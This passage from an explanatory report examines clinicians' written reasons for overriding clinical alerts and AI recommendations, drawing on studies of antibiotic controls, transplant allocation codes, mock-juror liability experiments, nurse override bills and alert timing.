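Requiring a reason can also distort records that the hospital uses for other purposes. In 1998 the University of Virginia's hospital began an antibiotic control programme that relied on staff rather than an algorithm. Doctors had to document an infection to justify the drugs, and the recorded rate of hospital-acquired infections suddenly rose by 30 per cent.

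Calfee, Brooks and colleagues (2003), in *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections*, found no real outbreak. Recorded infections began to rise in the same month and wards as the programme, months before antibiotic use changed much. They concluded that doctors had lowered their threshold for recording an infection so that they could keep prescribing as before.

In Hospital Infection Control's *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak* (2000), Calfee attributed about half of the rise in the infection rate to fewer and shorter hospital stays. But the number of recorded infections also rose, from 146 to 171 a month, and infections with no identified germ roughly doubled. He described these as "gray zone" cases, patients with a fever or other symptoms but no obvious infection.

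The doctors presumably suspected an infection in the patients they treated for one, so they weren't exactly lying. But they had previously treated such patients without committing to a diagnosis, and the new requirement led them to record suspected infections as diagnoses. A predictive model trained on those records would learn that infections had become more common when only the paperwork had changed.

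### What angry comments reveal

Short override reasons can help the people who maintain the software even when they are almost useless to the next doctor. Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital network, let clinicians type comments when they overrode its fixed-rule alerts. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients already taking one called carvedilol. One clinician wrote, "you are stupid". Another wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", which identified the drug the rule had missed because the software had filed it under a different class.

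In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues examined the 120 rules that had received at least ten comments. They read a sample of comments on each rule and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic. They found 62 broken rules and another 13 that did not account for something important in the chart. These 75 rules were more than a quarter of the 282 that had triggered alerts during the study.

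Aaron and colleagues called a rule broken if even one alert contradicted the rule's own logic, so many of the 62 rules may have worked most of the time. But some faults were large. An alert about low potassium also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. Fixing this cut the number of alerts from 977 to 474 a week.

The tone of the comments helped identify faulty rules. Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often their comments contained words and punctuation that suggested annoyance. Of the top 20 rules, 16 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random 20. Ranking them by number of comments did worse than chance. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so Partners decided that staff could read all of them every day.

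The exceptions in Persell and colleagues' study were useful in the same way. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, doctors reported in 78 of them (12 per cent) that the patient didn't have the diagnosis that had triggered the alert, which points to an error in the patient's record.

The Partners comments were meant for audits rather than for colleagues reading the chart. A doctor is less likely to write "you are stupid" where patients and colleagues can see it, so a hospital that makes reasons public to encourage careful prescribing may lose its frankest reports of faults. Comments may also be less useful for finding faults in a predictive model. "K is 4.3" proves that an alert for potassium below 3.0 has misfired, but a model that gives a patient a 12 per cent risk has no such condition to check. A comment might reveal that the model lacked some information, but showing that its scores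 were wrong would require many patients' outcomes.

### Skipping patients on the transplant list

Organ transplants in the US provide a much larger test of recorded reasons. When a donor dies, a computer ranks the patients who could receive each organ, using fixed rules based on medical urgency, distance and other factors. The local organ procurement organisation must offer the organ to those patients in order. If it skips some of them, it enters a code to record why.

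The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs. Its *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes for departures from the allocation order. One is for a donor's medical urgency, two are for attempts to place an organ quickly, one is for "operational" reasons at the procurement organisation, and one is "other (specify)". An organisation can use the "operational" code truthfully without revealing why it skipped a patient.

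Departures used to be rare. *Deceased donor kidneys allocated out of sequence by organ procurement organizations* counted 1,544 out-of-sequence kidney transplants from 2015 to 2019, and three organisations were responsible for 64 per cent of them. The law firm Hooper Lundy, summarising a later study, gives 342 for 2020 (2 per cent of deceased-donor kidney transplants) and 2,927 for 2023 (16 per cent). In 2024 there were 4,595, or 22.6 per cent, according to HCPLive (2026). The studies don't all count departures in the same way, but the differences are far too small to explain the increase. Having to enter a code evidently did little to limit the rise.

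AOPO, the procurement organisations' association, defends the practice as a way to rescue organs that would otherwise go unused. Transplant centres often refuse organs from older or sicker donors, and going down a long list takes time. If rescue were the usual reason, organisations would probably leave the list only after many refusals. But HCPLive reports that the median position at which they left it fell from 393 to 28. The organisations may have learned to recognise difficult kidneys sooner, or stopped trying the list properly. The codes don't show which, because "expedited placement" records what the organisation did but not why that kidney needed it.

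Some departures were also hard to find. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* identified transplants for which the organisation had chosen "other, specify" and then typed something that clearly described a departure. These rose from 122 in 2021 to 430 in 2023, when they made up 12 per cent of all departures. Five organisations accounted for 66 per cent of them. The typed entries were true, but anyone who counted only the standard codes would have missed these departures. The kidneys were of slightly better quality than those with standard codes, which doesn't suggest that they were harder to place.

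### The federal response

In February 2025 HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants, ordered the OPTN to plan an audit of "other, specify" entries and hold members accountable for inaccurate coding. HRSA also demanded more specific refusal codes. The OPTN had updated the existing codes only twice in 25 years.

HRSA also rejected the organisations' main justification. A federal regulation lets a transplant centre give an organ to a different patient if the intended recipient can't use it and it would otherwise be wasted. HRSA said that this exception doesn't cover procurement organisations, and that even a transplant centre must justify using it for the particular organ. An organisation could therefore truthfully record that it feared wasting a kidney and still have broken the rules.

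The OPTN maintained that some departures were consistent with its policy. In May 2025 a letter from HRSA proposed identifying departures by the codes and also by searching the free text for terms such as "aggressive" and "open offer". In June HRSA accepted a definition based on the codes, so departures could be counted without first settling whether they were consistent with policy. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that the health department launched a public dashboard of departures in August, and puts them at 19 per cent of all transplants from deceased donors in 2024.

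A more serious problem emerged that autumn, when Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation, described how it recorded "open offers". Sometimes a transplant centre accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient instead. The procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no". In a letter that December, HRSA warned that this misrepresents the first patient's acceptance and hides the centre's decision to give the organ to someone else. The final data show only the latest response, so an auditor relying on them would see an ordinary refusal. HRSA found other unexplained changes in the raw data, including refusals changed to acceptances.

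The altered entry is false, even though the practice was meant to make transplants run more smoothly and Mid-America Transplant raised the problem itself. Better reason codes wouldn't have exposed it. HRSA could find such changes only because the system had kept the earlier responses.

By January 2026, HRSA was reporting monthly on each organisation's departures and its use of each code. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* gives a median departure rate of 15.5 per cent for the year to November 2025. In January, the OPTN board discussed a proposal to require every valid offer to be electronic, time-stamped and open to audit. In April, the OPTN reported that departures had fallen since 2025 and credited closer oversight. Several reforms were still in development or on hold, and GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the health department had no detailed plans for the next phase.

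The fall is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the count still depends on codes that the procurement organisations enter themselves. The OPTN is also working on an official fast route for kidneys that are difficult to place. Once that route exists, some transplants that now count as departures will comply with the rules, so the rate will fall even if the same patients get the same kidneys.

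### When software helps to write the reason

AI already helps some doctors word their reasons for ordering scans. *Impact of predictive text clinical decision support* describes an emergency department where software scores scan orders against standard criteria but can't score free text. When a doctor types a reason in their own words, an AI predictive text tool guides them to a standard one. The department's doctors placed 17,355 scan orders in six months.

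That tool helps the doctor choose a standard reason for an order; it doesn't write excuses for overriding an alert. But the reason chosen can determine whether an alert appears at all. If the tool's suggestions leaned towards reasons that score well, a hurried doctor could accept a slightly wrong one and unintentionally avoid the alert, making ordering look better in the hospital's records than it was.

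A language model with access to the chart could draft the override reason itself. Instead of "kidney stone", the box might contain a sentence about severe pain, kidney disease that rules out ibuprofen, and a three-day supply. That would help the next doctor if the details were correct, and Brown and colleagues' raters would probably have approved of it. But it would be much weaker evidence of what the doctor was thinking, because the model would write an equally fluent sentence whether the doctor had weighed the alternatives or clicked without reading the alert. If justification prompts work partly because doctors dislike writing a weak excuse, having a model write a convincing one for them may remove that effect too.

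Drafted reasons might also conceal faults in the alerts. A doctor who would have typed "NOT ON CYCLOSPORINE" may instead approve a general paragraph about clinical judgement, and the software team would lose evidence of the fault. Reviewers would have to rely less on a reason's wording and more on what they can check elsewhere, such as a laboratory result or whether anyone ordered the promised blood test.

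## Do liability and discipline make clinicians write to protect themselves?

Reviewers want to know whether override reasons are true, but the clinicians who write them may worry more about how they would look to a jury, a licensing board or a manager. If those readers punish disagreement with the software, clinicians have a motive to write reasons that protect themselves.

### Four ways a decision can turn out

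*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the cyst as highly suspicious for cancer. Following the tool would probably mean a biopsy.

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | The biopsy finds a cancer early | The patient has a needless biopsy |
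| The doctor overrides it | The cancer goes untreated for longer | The patient avoids a needless biopsy |

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that patients who sue for malpractice in the US or Germany must prove that the doctor breached a duty of care and that the breach injured them. A patient whose doctor found a cancer early, or spared them a biopsy, has no injury to sue over. A needless biopsy can do harm, but a late cancer diagnosis usually does more. In cancer diagnosis, a doctor's reason for overriding the AI is therefore most likely to come up in court when the override was a mistake.

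The reason could then help either side. If the doctor wrote that the lump was a fluid-filled cyst that hadn't changed since last year, a jury can see that the doctor considered the warning. If the doctor wrote "clinical judgement", the patient's lawyer can argue that the doctor saw the warning and had no answer to it. A promise to monitor the patient could be even worse for the doctor if nobody kept it. In the study of warnings about drug combinations, charts confirmed only about a third of these promises. Leaving the box empty doesn't hide the disagreement if the software logs its alerts.

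For the man with back pain, following the software is the greater danger because it advises against a scan. If the doctor agrees and the man has a tumour, the chart may contain no reason for agreeing. Blaming the software may not help the doctor much. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible when AI only makes suggestions. It also describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for ignoring a tool once it is accurate enough to be part of standard care.

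Licensing boards may take an interest even when nobody is hurt. A doctor who accepts correct advice without thinking is safe from a malpractice claim but not necessarily from the board, because the Federation of State Medical Boards expects doctors to have a rationale whether they follow AI or override it. A justification rule prompts doctors for a reason only when they override it.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

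Too few negligence cases have involved medical AI for researchers to study the verdicts, so they have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A fictional tool called Oncology-AI recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment decision harmed the patient.

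Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, and a higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. About a third of the 2,060 people who finished the survey failed comprehension checks. The main results come from the other 1,356, but including everyone made no real difference to the results.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts and not on juries. The table rearranges both studies' average ratings by the dose the patient received.

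| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed | Average gain from AI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.2 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.4 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.5 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.2 |

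In the 2020 experiment, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by 1.2 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by only about 0.7. Tobia and colleagues point out that the doctors with the two highest ratings had followed wrong advice, and those with the two lowest had rejected correct advice. These are the two situations in which patients come to harm, and participants were more forgiving of a doctor who made the same mistake as the software than of one who rejected correct advice.

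That advantage may be shrinking. Among Americans, it fell by about two-thirds between the two studies, perhaps because people have become less impressed by AI or because the surveys differed. In all three newer groups, ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were statistically equivalent when the AI recommended the high dose. Rejecting AI advice clearly lowered ratings only when the AI recommended the usual treatment.

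Doctors who have to justify an override are usually going against both the software and standard care, the combination that scored lowest in all four groups. In the antibiotic and BEAGLE trials, for example, the software's rules restated published guidelines. Even so, only one of the 16 averages in the table is below the midpoint of the scale. On the whole, participants thought a reasonable doctor could have made these decisions.

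### Missed findings on scans

Radiologists face this problem more often than most doctors, because AI already checks many of the scans they read. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 in which 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, which sells AI for radiology, reports the results.

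| What jurors learned about the AI | Held the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

At least half the jurors blamed a radiologist who had made the same mistake as the AI, so agreeing with the software gives only partial protection. The share who blamed the radiologist was 15 to 23 percentage points higher when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

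Telling jurors how reliable the tool was removed most of the penalty. When they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent, about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed.

According to Penn State, the researchers followed this with another version of the same hypothetical case. This time the AI always flagged the scan as abnormal, and the radiologist always concluded that there was no bleed. *Radiology Business' Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked at it twice. The radiologist was just as wrong either way, so jurors were evidently judging the radiologist's care as well as the result.

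These findings suggest that an override note might help a radiologist if it said that they had looked at the scan again, or that the tool often mistakes a certain shadow for blood. But the jurors learned such facts from the story they were given, not from a note written by the defendant, which they might have dismissed as self-serving. None of these experiments varied whether the doctor had written a reason or how good the reason was, so we can't tell from them how much protection a note provides.

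The experiments also begin after the harm has happened, whereas a doctor's overall legal risk depends on how often each choice leads to harm as well as on how jurors react. Suppose that following a recommendation would harm 30 of 100 similar patients and overriding it would harm ten. Even if juries blamed the doctor for every harmful override and only half of the harmful decisions to follow, overriding would lead to ten verdicts against the doctor and following to 15. A doctor who is confident that the software is wrong therefore usually has legal as well as medical reasons to override it, and liability pushes doctors towards the software mainly when the two choices carry similar risks of harm.

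The tools in these stories are more like predictive models than like the fixed rules used in most of the clinical trials, so this evidence is closer to modern AI. It applies less well to language models. A hospital can measure how often an AI that reads scans raises false alarms, but a language model answers many kinds of question and may have no single error rate to show a jury. It may also leave a fluent explanation in the chart, which a lawyer could read aloud alongside the doctor's brief reply.

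### Carelessness or a mistake in judgement

Dean Sittig, a professor of biomedical informatics in Houston, thinks emergency doctors should record why they follow or reject a computer's suggestion. Interviewed for *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (Kusterbeck, 2023), he says the chart should show that the doctor saw the recommendation, thought about it and decided what to do. If the doctor turns out to be wrong, the mistake then looks like "more of a judgment error than simple carelessness".

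His argument relies on the difference between what was clear at the time and what became clear later. Once everyone knows that the patient had a stroke, the alert looks obviously right. A note written on the day of the visit records what the doctor knew then, such as that the patient's symptoms had already gone. Without it, the doctor has to reconstruct the decision years later, when a jury has good reason to suspect an excuse.

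David Bates, who wrote the editorial about the Pennsylvania warfarin block, gives Kusterbeck similar advice. He recommends stating a reason specific to the patient, for example that a woman doesn't need the recommended pregnancy test because she has had a hysterectomy. He also thinks decision aids put emergency doctors in a better legal position, which seems to contradict Bernstein.

Bates and Bernstein may be thinking of different cases. Bates was discussing software that doctors override many times in a shift, often rightly, and Bernstein was describing a radiologist who missed something the AI had found. The jurors who learned that half of the AI's alarms were false were much more lenient, so a doctor who ignored a notoriously unreliable drug alert might be fairly safe too. Neither man was reporting verdicts from real cases.

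Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that the burden falls on the doctor who disagrees with the AI. A thyroid specialist who accepts the AI's warning only has to arrange a biopsy, while one who rejects it has to document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy and reassure the patient. If the AI was right, the specialist who rejected its warning may also be liable for the delay. A doctor in a busy clinic might well choose the biopsy, even though it could harm the patient.

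US and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' larger complaint is that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are short of time and often can't see how the tool reached its answer. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, similarly warn that clinicians may be blamed for errors they have little control over. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, says a growing body of research finds doctors poorly prepared for this kind of oversight.

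Sittig could accept most of this. He is advising a doctor who already has the software and may be sued, and for that doctor a specific note is probably worth a minute's work. Toro-Tobon and colleagues ask whether the health system should depend on that doctor to catch the software's mistakes. A rule requiring such notes can protect doctors who have good reasons for rejecting a recommendation and still be a poor way to make the software safe.

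### Pressure from employers

Managers can penalize clinicians for disagreeing with the AI even if no one sues. Nurses are especially vulnerable to this because they often follow protocols and work under more senior staff.

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described one case in *Scientific American*'s "AI enters the exam room". An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter, which meant the woman's kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

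The hospital would not discuss the case, but a spokesperson said that AI supports its care teams' judgement and does not supersede it. That may well be its policy, but in this case a protocol turned the AI's warning into an order. A box for override reasons would have made little difference to the two people arguing at the bedside, because a justification rule depends on the person who disagrees with the software having the authority to override it.

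Advisory Board (2024) describes a survey of nurses, apparently by the union National Nurses United, in which 60 per cent of respondents said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Among nurses in facilities where automated systems predict patients' outcomes, risks and discharge needs, 40 per cent said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. The union campaigns against the way hospitals use AI, and nurses who share its concerns may have been more likely to respond.

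Other complaints are about having to respond to alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. This is a consultation mandate, and Mitchell objects to the time it takes. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors these tools rigorously and care teams make the decisions.

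In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former Kaiser advice-line nurses said managers routinely criticise them for spending more than 15 minutes with a patient. One wanted to comfort a woman who had just learned she was dying, but held back. "Am I going to get disciplined for going off script," the nurse asked herself. Kaiser says it does not use average call time to assess performance. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union representative who has accompanied colleagues to evaluation meetings, had not seen anyone fired over long calls. The dispute is about monitoring and call length, so it doesn't show that Kaiser punishes nurses for overriding recommendations.

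*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, draws on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources. Wells and Park argue that employers often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. That uncertainty would give nurses a reason to write defensively. Focus groups can show how this problem arises, but not how common it is. The institute is openly critical of large technology companies, and Wells urged health workers at a union convention to scrutinise AI in their workplaces, according to AFT's *Healthcare workers must be vigilant about how AI is used*. Hospitals say that AI helps nurses work more efficiently and eases burnout and understaffing, according to the Manila Bulletin.

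The accounts in Scientific American and The Markup are better evidence that clinicians fear punishment than that they receive it. Neither includes a figure for how many nurses or doctors employers have disciplined for overriding an algorithm. The most specific allegation of dismissal comes from the former naviHealth case manager, who was supposed to meet a target for patients' length of stay. Fear can still affect what clinicians write, even if no manager acts on the notes.

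### A federal bill on the right to override

Some US politicians want to make such punishment illegal. The *Right to Override Act*, a bill that Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require employers to let clinicians override software promptly when they judge that overriding it is appropriate for the patient. The bill covers both software based on clinical guidelines and models that learn from data.

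Under the bill, employers could not dismiss, demote or discipline anyone for such an override, or respond with a bad performance review or a harsher work schedule. The Department of Labor could fine them up to $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeat. The bill also covers people who make coverage decisions for insurers, so it might protect a case manager who refused to end a patient's stay on the date a model had forecast.

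Employers would also need a policy against sharing override data about an identifiable clinician. The bill defines this data broadly, as anything related to whether someone followed or departed from the software's output. Read literally, the bill could rule out accountable justification, which works by letting colleagues see the clinician's reason in the chart. It might also prevent managers from ranking clinicians by their unresolved warnings, as Penda did. Regulators would have to decide whether ordinary medical notes count as override data.

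The ban on sharing does not apply to legal actions over malpractice or negligence, so a patient's lawyer could still obtain the override log and the written reason. The bill would give clinicians less to fear from their managers, but those who write to protect themselves in a lawsuit would have as much reason to do so as before.

Markey says he has heard from nurses who cannot override software without someone else's permission, according to MeriTalk. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the president of National Nurses United says the union supports the bill because nurses need protection when a prediction doesn't match what they know about a patient. *PolicySoup's Right to Override Act* listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026, with no further activity. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

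### California's veto

California came closer to passing such a law. Assembly Bill 2575, by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, would have required health facilities to tell staff that they could override clinical decision support when they judged it appropriate, according to the California Assembly (2026). Workers who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, according to an earlier analysis by the California Legislature. The bill would have protected workers who followed the software as well as those who overrode it.

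Suppose a tool recommends the wrong dose and a nurse gives it. If the patient sues, the developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the tool was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the developer's mistake and the patient's injury. According to CalMatters, the bill would also have barred developers and hospitals from using that defence. Clinicians could still have been liable for their own negligence, but they would have been less likely to take the blame alone.

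Supporters included National Nurses United (2026), which said the bill would let nurses override AI without fear and stop companies from using nurses as scapegoats. Some health professionals wrote to oppose it. According to a California Assembly analysis, opponents wrote that AI is best suited to supporting licensed professionals. Supporters would be unlikely to disagree with that, so the two sides probably differed over how to protect professional judgement, not whether to protect it.

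Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to *Nonalgorithmic's California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an article by Azra Bihorac, he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond that office's expertise. He did not mention the limit on the superseding-cause defence, so it is unclear whether he opposed that too.

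His objection is reasonable, because an employer accused of retaliation will usually say that it disciplined the nurse for poor care, and somebody then has to decide whether the override was sound. The federal bill has the same weakness, because it would send retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor. A specific written reason would help the nurse, since it could show that the override was about the patient.

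Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. It also forbids AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. But as Nonalgorithmic reports, AB 2575's proposed protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm did not become law. A nurse whose employer punishes her for using her own judgement therefore does not have the specific remedy that bill would have provided.

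### What researchers have measured

Some experimental evidence suggests that clinicians have a reason to document defensively, since mock jurors judge a doctor more harshly for a mistake that the software would have prevented. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, doctors were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment conflicts with the AI's, for example when a tool flags a patient as suicidal. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

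The claim that worry about liability or discipline changes what clinicians write is an inference, and their notes offer little support for it. If clinicians wrote mainly to protect themselves in court, they should respond to justification prompts with careful explanations. In the Chicago pilot projects, they often left the box empty or typed only a few words, which looks more like haste than self-protection. But those alerts concerned routine prescriptions and tests, so a lawsuit may have seemed unlikely. A doctor who sends a patient with chest pain home against the software's advice might write much more.

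Doctors might also protect themselves by following the recommendation, since that is the easiest way to avoid a damaging entry in the notes. The rule would then produce defensive medicine instead of defensive documentation, and a hospital that studied only the reasons doctors gave for overriding the AI would miss it.

Researchers could test both inferences fairly cheaply. They could show mock jurors the same harmful override with an empty reason box, a stock phrase or a specific reason, and compare the verdicts. They could also tell one group of doctors that their reasons will go into the patient's chart, and another that only the software team will read them. If the first group wrote longer and more cautious notes, or overrode less often when the software was wrong, that would be direct evidence that doctors were protecting themselves.

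## How much work does the rule add?

Longer and more cautious notes would also take more time to write. Even a short reason takes a few seconds, and the clinician first has to read the recommendation and may check it against the chart. Some policies then require a colleague's approval, and somebody has to read the reasons later if the hospital wants to learn from them.

### Seconds at the screen, minutes in the chart

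The most detailed timings come from Duke University's health system. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) used software logs to measure how long 1.2 million simple pop-up alerts stayed open. Hospital clinicians typically took just over 2 seconds when they could close an alert with one click, and a median of 7.1 seconds when they had to type a response or choose one from a menu. In outpatient clinics, the figures were a little over 3 seconds and 6 seconds.

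Having to answer therefore seems to add about three to five seconds. The comparison is rough because the alerts that required an answer differed from those that didn't. The logs also combine menu choices with typed answers, so writing a sentence probably takes longer.

Clinicians get quicker at answering these prompts with practice. When Duke introduced an alert that asked clinicians to explain their response to a patient's high blood pressure, they took a median of 10 seconds to answer in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. They may have learned where to find the right option or stopped thinking about the question.

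Checking a patient's record takes much longer than answering an alert. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care doctors could open when they chose. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after about a third of them. In those cases, they spent a mean of 106 seconds on the patient in the five minutes after opening the alert, compared with 26 seconds on the alert when they didn't go to the record. A careful doctor would do some of this checking even if using the AI were voluntary, so the rule doesn't add all of that time. But if the rule works by making doctors check before they override, it adds closer to a minute or two per override than seven seconds.

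Postponing an alert may not save time. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* used activity data from the records of cancer clinics and found that staff spent 53 seconds per visit completing a screening alert and 52 seconds postponing it. The alert appeared an average of 2.7 times before anyone completed it.

The time it takes to get approval is largely unmeasured. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* points out that the Cleveland Clinic's savings estimate for its block on repeat tests left out the time physicians spent telephoning the laboratory. That time was probably small. If physicians called about roughly 3 per cent of the 11,790 blocked orders, they made about 350 calls in two years. At an assumed five minutes each, the calls took about 30 hours. A block that was often wrong would lead to far more calls.

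### Forty recommendations in a shift

In an invented example, a clinician sees 40 recommendations in a shift and takes 30 seconds to write each reason. That is longer than the times at Duke, but it leaves time for a full sentence. The table also shows how long a colleague would need to read the reasons or to check them. The five minutes for a check is the upper limit from Persell and colleagues' review of recorded exceptions.

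| Task | 6 overrides | 36 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician writes each reason (30 seconds) | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Colleague only reads each reason (10 seconds) | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Colleague checks each reason against the chart (5 minutes) | 30 minutes | 3 hours |

With the same software, the rule takes clinicians six times as long to follow when they disagree six times as often. The 90 per cent override rate in the right-hand column is the average researchers found for warnings about drug combinations. A rule that also required reasons for agreeing would take the clinician 20 minutes at either override rate.

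Checking the reasons could take more time than writing them. If each check took five minutes, checking all the reasons from 20 such clinicians would take 10 hours a day at the lower override rate and 60 at the higher one. Five minutes may be too little for a complicated patient. Usage data in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* showed that clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds reviewing the chart for an ordinary visit before they had an AI tool to summarise it. But doctors in *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* took a mean of 24 minutes to review a complex patient's chart. A hospital with a high override rate could realistically check only a sample.

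Whether the time is worth spending depends on what it prevents. At Penda's clinics, a rule might have required about 200 explanations per 1,000 visits, which would have taken 100 minutes to write at 30 seconds each. Many hospitals would consider that time well spent if it prevented even one treatment failure, so writing time is a weak objection to a rule about serious decisions. It is a much stronger objection when most alerts are irrelevant, as in Seoul, where doctors would have had to explain hundreds of correct overrides.

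### Interruptions and errors

Most clinicians spend little time on alerts in total. At Duke, the median was 49 seconds a month for hospital alerts and 28 seconds for outpatient ones, although these figures exclude warnings about drug combinations, which the researchers couldn't time. Elias and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue probably comes from being interrupted rather than from the time lost.

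They also cite earlier research that links interruptions to orders for the wrong patient and other safety problems. Their own logs recorded how long alerts stayed open but not whether clinicians then made mistakes, so the logs can't show that pop-ups cause errors. A justification prompt could plausibly cause errors, because it interrupts the clinician during ordering and takes longer to clear than an ordinary alert.

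The timing of an alert also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant described opening a chart with a specific goal and getting an alert about something that wasn't a priority just then. Staff said they dismissed such alerts quickly, but that useful alerts saved them time and gave them less to remember.

Alert fatigue is hard to measure. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Most of the reviews counted alerts and overrides. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses, which would distinguish a doctor worn down by alerts from one who is right to ignore a poor alert.

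Surveys rely on what doctors remember and choose to admit. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) surveyed prescribers at a Japanese university hospital. Of those who responded, 81 per cent thought there were too many alerts, and 55 per cent said they sometimes dismissed them unread. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and doctors who dislike alerts may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents also found alerts useful, and 39 per cent said that one had prevented a serious prescribing error.

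The hospital then removed two kinds of alert that together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. Prescriptions for the "powerful drugs" covered by one alert fell slightly. The other alert had appeared for prescriptions with seven or more drugs, and the share of these prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point. Takizawa and colleagues observed no harm to patients connected with the change. Both alerts had been easy to dismiss and had apparently not changed most prescriptions.

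### Burnout and AI tools that add tasks

In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that hospitals often add AI to existing work without taking anything away. Clinicians have to verify a risk score, acknowledge the alert and explain any departure from the advice, even when they already had a clear view of the patient. Modi blames the resulting burnout on how leaders organise the work, and recommends letting clinicians override AI without unnecessary paperwork. The article is a perspective with no new data. Modi reports that clinicians who saw more alerts also reported more emotional exhaustion, but this association may arise because busier wards have both more alerts and more exhausted staff.

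The same problem affects research on electronic inboxes. *Association of Electronic Health Record Inbasket Message Characteristics With Physician Burnout* cites earlier studies that found more burnout among doctors who received more messages or spent more time on them. The messages may contribute to burnout, but burnt-out doctors may also take longer to answer them.

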